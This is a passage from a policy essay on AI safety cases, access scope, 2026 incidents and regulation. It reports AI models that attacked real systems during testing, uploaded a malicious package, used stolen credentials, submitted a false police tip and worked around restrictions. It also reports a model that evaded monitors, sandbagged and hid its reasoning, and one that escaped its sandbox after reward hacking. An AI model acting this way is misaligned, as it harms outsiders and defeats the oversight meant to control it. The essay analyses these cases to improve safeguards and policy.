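- **Users.** Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited group of organisations in a programme called Daybreak got the model first. Customers on paid ChatGPT plans and developers were to follow within days.
- **Uses.** The general version could do defensive work such as reviewing code for security, but OpenAI blocked tasks such as writing exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber abilities, with approved Daybreak users to follow.
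- **Autonomy.** OpenAI monitors all outside use in which the model has tools. If the monitor flags an action in ChatGPT or the coding product Codex, the user may have to review it before the model continues. For developers who connect through the programming interface, the task stops.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these checks could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. The launch list also left out free accounts. Payment leaves a trail and makes a banned account more expensive to replace, so this restriction probably reduces attempts by attackers, though a stolen card would get round it. Asking users to review a flagged action is a sensible check on a model that oversteps its instructions, but a hostile user would simply approve the action, so the developer has to rely on its misuse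 classifiers to stop such users.

OpenAI's evidence about Astra's behaviour is mixed. It built a test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the evaluation its models were taking when they attacked Hugging Face. The test gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Because the test is modelled on a past incident, it is better evidence that OpenAI has fixed that problem than that it has prevented the next one. In a broader simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, a much smaller improvement.

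Astra is also harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the model has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to, the model could deliberately underperform without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI had seen this mostly when it instructed the model to evade. A safety case would still have to show that the better training outweighs the weaker monitoring.

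The scope grew in another way on 29 September, when OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. An agent that works continuously has more chances to do harm than one that answers only when asked, even with the same users. OpenAI was right to update the document, because an argument for the 3 September product would not automatically cover dots.

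### Harm during testing

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of unintended action its models took on real websites. The models ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved US federal, state or local government sites. Anthropic judged the effects minimal.

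The best-known case involved Haiku 4.5, whose task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it filled in a Philadelphia police form, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police first heard of this when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The tip never reached an investigator because the website's filter, which Anthropic didn't run, had marked it as spam.

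The model's instructions had forbidden it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that they had not forbidden it to submit forms. This omission is a small failure of hazard coverage. Capability thresholds would not have helped, because Haiku 4.5 is far from Anthropic's strongest model. Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning that a model works around a restriction when it can't finish a task. That explanation fits the police form less well, because no restriction prevented the model from submitting it.

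Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

The hacking incidents that Anthropic had disclosed over the summer were more serious. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's database. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), put most of the blame on the test environment. The models had been told that they had no internet access, and they had treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

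In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, changing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had seen no sign of misbehaviour this severe in its audits before release. In a replica of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

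In August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system, according to a news article posted by Rep. Lieu's office (2026). As in Anthropic's summer incidents, an outside testing company had misconfigured the environment.

### Why training and testing need a safety case

Scope is usually measured by how many people can use a model, so a model in testing, which has no public users, has the narrowest scope possible. The models in these incidents still harmed outsiders because they could reach the internet. When a model causes harm by itself, the systems it can reach matter more than the number of people who can use it.

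Testers also remove safeguards on purpose to learn what the model can do without them. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. OpenAI similarly believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Because the tests run without these safeguards, a safeguard argument for the public product can't show that the tests are safe, which depends almost entirely on containment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of containment, the configuration of the test environment.

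Rare failures become likely over many test runs, much as they do in public use. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had attacked real systems, or about one in 23,500. The rate may be far higher in runs where the internet was open and the intended target was out of reach. The company had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts. A reviewer who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

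Training also belongs in the argument because it shapes how the released model behaves. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In later simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy an automated grader. Anthropic's production models did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations. But during a month-long freeze in the spring, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using for problems including cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration. A claim that a public model is trustworthy therefore depends partly on claims about the quality of its training environments.

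Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow rules that could form the core of a safety case for testing. Under these rules, tests run by default in a sandbox with no internet connection, which the tester verifies before every evaluation. The tester has the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirms that the task has a solution, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way out of the sandbox. The prompt states limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions of the environment, because descriptions may turn out to be false. A live monitor ends any run that goes outside the limits. OpenAI's September guidelines on safety cases for training cover similar topics.

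### How quickly developers noticed and acted

| Problem | When it began | When somebody found it | First restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass of Fable 5 | Release on 9 June | By 12 June | 12 June |
| Astra possibly at the Critical level | Tests in early August | 6 August | 7 August |
| Anthropic's hacking incidents | January to July | 23 July to August | 23 July |
| False police tip | 18 July | By 7 October | By 9 October |

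The developers acted quickly once they knew of a problem. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 the day the government ordered it to, and stopped its cyber evaluations the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Both companies could probably take a system offline within the one day that the cyber template allows.

Detection was quick only where someone was already looking. Amazon's researchers were trying to bypass Fable 5, and OpenAI had planned its tests of Astra. Nobody was watching the other incidents closely as they happened, and the oldest took about seven months to find. Anthropic started searching only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

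OpenAI's new targets would let staff stop a run much sooner, within about an hour of the system flagging it, but only if the monitor recognises the problem. By comparison, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against the UK institute's Zero Energy network took 15.4 hours. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the summer's incidents, the live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. A separate set, which reviews models' written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had concluded that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted that conclusion.

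The developers also restored or widened access quickly. Fable 5 was available again after 19 days, and Astra went from a possible Critical rating to release in 27 days. An outside reviewer who took as long as METR took to review Anthropic's August risk report could not have examined a full safety case before either decision. Government testers did, however, check Fable 5's safeguards.

### How much a few cases can show

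None of these episodes was a controlled experiment, so nobody knows what attackers would have done if Mythos had been public in April, or if Fable 5 had stayed available in June with its old classifier. Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 comes close to a test of safeguards because they share a model, but they have different users as well as different safeguards. For mild kinds of misuse, developers could get better evidence by applying a new safeguard to randomly chosen accounts first and comparing them with the rest.

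Several months without a catastrophe after a release are also weak evidence of safety. Suppose Fable 5 caused no catastrophe in its first five months back on the market. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, that record would rule out only rates above about seven a year.

Nearly all the dates and explanations come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's change of mind between July and September suggests that even a frank first account can be wrong. METR's agreement to investigate the hacking incidents should help, because it gives METR access to transcripts and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. The number of incidents each company has reported is a poor guide to which is safest. Anthropic found its fourth hacking incident only because it searched a second time, and a company that has reported none may not have searched.

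## Commercial, public and legal incentives to widen scope

Anthropic returned Fable 5 to the market after 19 days, and OpenAI released Astra less than a month after first suspecting it was a "Critical" model. Both companies had strong commercial reasons to move quickly. Buhl and colleagues held that wide access also benefits the public, but only to the extent that assurance is possible. Developers don't always have a reason to respect that condition.

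### What wide access is worth to a developer

Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026 and was talking of a possible $30 trillion market. That is about a quarter of the world's annual economic output, and no company could reach it with a model serving only a few hundred vetted customers.

Waiting also puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, said that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days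 before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. If models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR found, those of a rival that kept going would grow by about 30% in six weeks and 9% in two weeks.

Restricting who may use a finished model costs less than pausing development, because the remaining customers still pay. OpenAI at first offered its GPT-6 Cyber model only to a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*), and such customers may pay more for abilities that the public can't get. Withdrawing a model altogether is expensive. If a public model earned $20 million a day, a 19-day suspension would cost $380 million, minus whatever customers spent on the company's older models in the meantime.

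Wrongful refusals cost money more gradually. Suppose a coding assistant has a million daily users, wrongly blocks one in 200 of them each day, and loses 2% of those to a competitor. The company would lose 100 subscribers a day. At $20 a month each, a year of these losses would reduce its annual subscription revenue by about $9 million. That is small for a company of this size, but wrongful refusals fall mostly on programmers and scientists, who may be among its best customers. Staff also see complaints about blocked harmless requests every day, while they may never learn of a harmful answer that got through. Everyday commercial pressure therefore mostly pushes companies to make their classifiers more lenient.

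Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for its mission. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances force its decision.

### What the public gains

The public case for wide access is strongest in cyber defence, where defenders and attackers can use the same model to find flaws. OpenAI's October 2026 policy blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can use advanced AI to find and fix weaknesses before those abilities become widespread among attackers.

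The argument depends on how long repairs take. Suppose a new model can find a flaw in software that 1,000 hospitals use, and 80% of them install a fix within 60 days of the flaw's discovery. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers could try all 1,000. If defenders get it 60 days earlier, about 200 hospitals are still exposed when attackers get it. This is a good reason to give many defenders access before the public, so it doesn't support opening the strongest cyber abilities to anonymous users on the day of release.

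OpenAI's earlier plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), fits this reading. According to TechInformed, the plan relies mainly on tiered access for vetted users, including state and local governments and smaller providers of critical infrastructure, rather than limiting access to a small group of approved organisations. This would widen the scope well beyond the 150 security teams in the earlier example, though OpenAI would still know who its users were.

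OpenAI has a financial interest in this argument because it sells defensive products under the name Daybreak, and it is offering defenders $1 billion in credits to use them. The blueprint asks governments to require both AI developers and companies that use AI to secure their systems. This would bind OpenAI, but it would also lead those companies to buy more of the kind of products OpenAI sells. The point about repair times does not depend on who makes it, but OpenAI's judgement that defenders currently have the advantage deserves more scrutiny because it implies that they should buy soon.

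Medicine is the other large benefit that developers cite. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is even partly right, keeping a useful model from researchers leads to preventable deaths, and a fair assessment of a narrow scope has to include them.

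A laboratory looking for drugs doesn't need anonymous access, so a developer can check who runs it before giving it advanced biology capabilities. The public can have everything else, since a person asking about a rash doesn't need a model that can design viruses. This arrangement most hurts legitimate users who are hard to vet, such as an independent security researcher or a biologist at a small university abroad. A developer that wants the public benefits of a broad scope could spend money on vetting these users faster, which may be cheaper than defending open access to the same capabilities.

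The public also benefits from being able to trust AI. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that AI won't spread through the British economy if people don't trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged their trust. A careless release can therefore reduce later use of AI. Because a loss of trust hurts every AI company, the developer responsible suffers only part of the harm.

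### When the developer gains and society loses

Suppose widening access to a model would earn the developer $1 billion and benefit users by $3 billion, but add $5 billion of expected harm to other people. The developer expects to bear 5% of that harm, or $0.25 billion. It therefore gains $0.75 billion by going ahead, even though society loses $1 billion.

Now suppose the developer could spend $0.3 billion on safeguards that cut the expected harm to $1.5 billion.

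| Net gain, in billions of dollars | No wider access | Wider access, no new safeguards | Wider access with new safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 0 | −1 | 2.2 |
| Developer bearing 5% of the harm | 0 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Developer bearing 25% of the harm | 0 | −0.25 | 0.325 |

Wide access with the safeguards is the best option for society. A developer that bears 5% of the harm does slightly better by leaving them out. Once it bears more than about 8.6%, it does better by including them, because its share of the $3.5 billion of harm they prevent exceeds their $0.3 billion cost. If the safeguards don't exist yet, the developer prefers to keep access narrow only if it bears more than 20% of the harm.

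Making the developer pay for all the harm can also block worthwhile releases. Suppose a release has $4 billion of expected benefit and $2 billion of expected harm, so society would be $2 billion better off. The developer would turn it down because it earns only $1 billion, with the rest of the benefit going to users. In this example the developer's decision matches society's if it bears a quarter of the harm, which is also its share of the benefit. A developer that could charge users more would capture more of the benefit, so it could bear a larger share of the harm and still go ahead with worthwhile releases.

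Liability law is the usual way to raise the developer's share, but contracts can reduce it again. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, the Joint Committee on Human Rights (2026), a committee of British MPs and peers, complains that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. It points out that these organisations are often less powerful and less able to identify the risks. In the earlier example, a contract might make the hospital responsible for errors in the summaries, although the developer knows more about why the model makes them.

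Amodei wants any new American law to leave existing liability in place. Companies would still be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI legislation. A good safety case would then help a developer show that it was careful. But a frank list of known weaknesses could also help someone suing the company, so lawyers may advise it to write less down. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think that liability can't ensure safety on its own.

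One reason is the size of the possible harm. The $5 billion expected harm in the example could be a 1% chance of a $500 billion catastrophe. If the company could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt, its expected payment would be $0.5 billion, or 10% of the expected harm, even if it were legally liable for all of the harm. That is enough to make the safeguards worth buying, but not to stop the company from widening access if no safeguards are available.

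Compulsory insurance would make the developer pay for the risk before any loss occurred. An insurer that had to cover the whole loss would charge at least $5 billion without the safeguards and $1.5 billion with them. The insurer would have a strong reason to read the safety case critically, and the developer would have a strong reason to improve it. But at either price, the developer wouldn't widen access unless users paid more. Insurers also need some record of past losses to set a price, and none exists for AI catastrophes. Insurance is therefore likely to work better for ordinary failures, such as a wrong dose in a medical summary.

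An audit instead makes a weak safety case less likely to succeed. Suppose an auditor always passes a release with the new safeguards but blocks one without them half the time. Leaving out the safeguards is then worth $0.375 billion to the developer, compared with $0.625 billion for including them. Even catching a weak case one time in five would be enough to make including them more profitable. But the auditor has to see the evidence, and METR couldn't in its review of Anthropic's August argument on misalignment. Anthropic now says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This could make audits much more demanding, as long as Anthropic can't end the access when it dislikes the findings.

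### What one company can do alone

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, partly because of competition. The original 2023 policy required a matching set of safeguards for any model that reached a capability threshold. The company hoped rivals would copy the approach and governments would act once models became dangerous enough.

Anthropic's policy had some of its intended effects. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, and that it could do so alone at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. But the thresholds were more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it couldn't argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. That ambiguity made it hard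 to persuade other companies or governments to act.

Anthropic also concluded that it might be unable to put some of the later safeguards in place without collective action. It cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that protecting model weights from the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Risk reports must discuss any gap between the company's own protections and its recommendations for the industry. The policy also adds a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic calls nonbinding but will grade itself on.

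There is a good case for the change, because a promise that nobody can keep isn't much use as a safeguard. Readers of a safety case also benefit from knowing how far a company's protections fall short of what it considers adequate. However, a company can now disclose such a gap and still release the model, which is hard to reconcile with the principle that the developer must show the system to be safe. A system doesn't become safe without a safeguard just because the company can't provide it. Karpf objects that companies racing for market share shouldn't regulate themselves, and this applies here because Anthropic decides which protections it can realistically provide.

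### Judging risk relative to rivals

A related idea is that a developer may relax its safeguards if a rival has already released an equally dangerous system. OpenAI said in its April 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

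Defenders of such clauses argue that a developer should answer for the harm its release adds. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, blocking it burdens legitimate users and protects almost nobody. Anthropic used this reasoning when it found that much weaker models could write the exploit that Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable 5. A careful company that kept restrictions its rivals had dropped might also lose its customers to those rivals, and most of its influence over the industry as a result.

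This argument is a problem because every company can use it. Suppose 100 attackers a year look for help with some attack, and four developers have models that could provide it.

| Developers without strong safeguards | Attackers who get help | Added by the latest developer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | |
| One | 70 | 60 |
| Two | 85 | 15 |
| Three | 92 | 7 |
| Four | 95 | 3 |

The fourth developer can truthfully say that its decision barely matters. Any one of the four could say the same about restoring its safeguards, because doing so alone would deny help to only three attackers. But if all four restored their safeguards, 85 fewer attackers would get help. Judging each release only by the risk it adds lets the least careful developer set the standard for the rest.

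The developer with the strongest model also can't rely much on the comparison, because nobody else has released an equivalent model. Other developers have to show that an attacker could use the rival model as easily and cheaply as theirs, and a company that wants to relax its rules shouldn't be the only judge of that. A safety case could state both the added risk from the developer's model and the total risk from all available models. The added risk would help the developer decide about its own release, and governments could use the total to determine when every company needs to act together.

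### A shared limit

OpenAI proposed such joint action in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on "common limits" on their models' abilities. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes another part of the proposal, that developers should share norms for attacking one another's safety cases before they first use such models. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman said the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin notes that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

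Pachocki's suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the model's loss, or average error per token. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of about 2, meaning the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging a drawback of publishing OpenAI's scores, which is that it helped competitors see where the company stood.

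Davidmanheim objects that the scores aren't comparable, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens. A total loss of 7,000 on a passage works out to 0.70 per token for a model that splits it into 10,000 tokens, but 0.50 for one that splits it into 14,000. Developers could fix this by measuring loss per word or per character on a shared set of texts.

A more serious problem is that loss doesn't capture every gain in capability. In his reply of 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's scores and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But he pointed out that loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would therefore give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could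 also use the waiting time to find better ways to train models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives an example from OpenAI's models. A limit based on loss alone would have treated GPT-4o and o3 the same, because their loss was roughly equal, but they scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, still support a limit on pre-training perplexity if a reasonable third party enforces it. They point out that a model trained never to produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable, so auditors would have to look for subtler versions of this trick. Like Kaplan, they expect companies to keep finding better training methods while the limit is in place, and they warn that models could then improve very quickly once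 it was loosened.

They add that perplexity is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because it is a concrete number. This is a fair criticism of a safety case in which the developer chooses the objective, the scope and the evidence. But staying within a perplexity limit shows only that a model is below an agreed level of ability. A developer could meet the limit and still give everyone the model with weak safeguards. The limit would mainly help by reducing developers' fear that a rival will pull ahead while they wait, which is one of the strongest reasons to widen access too early.

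### What the law asks developers to show

| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | A safety framework, and a written justification for accepting each model's severe risks | The European Commission can evaluate models and restrict their sale |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 15 days | State bodies can verify companies' claims |
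| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Independent audits every year from 2028 |

The Paypers compares the three state laws in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the audits in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Companies can show that they comply with the European Act by following the voluntary Code of Practice.

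The European rules come closest to requiring a safety case. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy both California's law and the European Code, says that OpenAI records why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions may invalidate that justification. The framework covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It applies to released models and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might evade oversight. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI must add protections or hold the model back.

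OpenAI's framework rewards better assurance, because the company has to make an argument and say what would defeat it. It can also reward a narrower release, since OpenAI considers how it distributes a model when choosing protections. But OpenAI itself judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework defines severe harm as including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, so a developer could satisfy the framework without showing that anyone should rely on the model's medical advice.

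California's law leaves more to the companies. They design their own practices and publish the evidence, which government bodies can then check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, supports this approach as a first step. The approach is meant partly to produce evidence for later laws. According to the study, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the companies' frameworks should be. This matters for scope because a company takes on less legal risk by promising less. If auditors in Illinois check mainly whether a developer followed its own framework, developers with vague frameworks will pass most easily.

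Penalties differ greatly between the EU and New York. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in August 2026. For a developer with $30 billion in sales, that could reach $0.9 billion. In the earlier example, the developer gained an extra $0.125 billion by leaving out the safeguards, so a 14% chance of such a fine would be enough to deter it. New York's $1 million penalty would not deter it, even if it were certain. Most of the incentive there would have to come from reputation and the threat of lawsuits.

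### Proposals for stricter rules

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in Britain's approach, including no definition of acceptable risk, no independent verification of safety claims, and no power to stop a developer. The committee also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, which in practice means published weights. Such a rule would favour developers that keep a model on their own servers, where they can still withdraw it. A legal definition of acceptable risk would probably do more for safety cases than anything else on the list, because developers now choose the standard they have to meet.

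Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. Companies would have to check the identity of customers who want large amounts of computing power or greater access to dangerous abilities. Every AI agent would have an accountable owner and only the permissions its task requires.

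These rules would let a developer offer most of a model's abilities to the public and restrict the rest to people it has identified. They would also suit Microsoft, which sells cloud computing and security software and already knows who many of its business customers are. A small company might struggle to pay for the same identity checks. The proposal for government testing is less self-serving, because it would let the government delay Microsoft's own frontier models.

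Testing before release encourages developers to improve their assurance if the government tests the product people will use, including its tools and safeguards. Otherwise, companies could submit evidence about a plain chat model and then release an agent. A regulator could guard against this by setting the list of severe harms itself and requiring each safety case to cover every use the product allows. A developer that wanted a shorter safety case would then have to release a more limited product.
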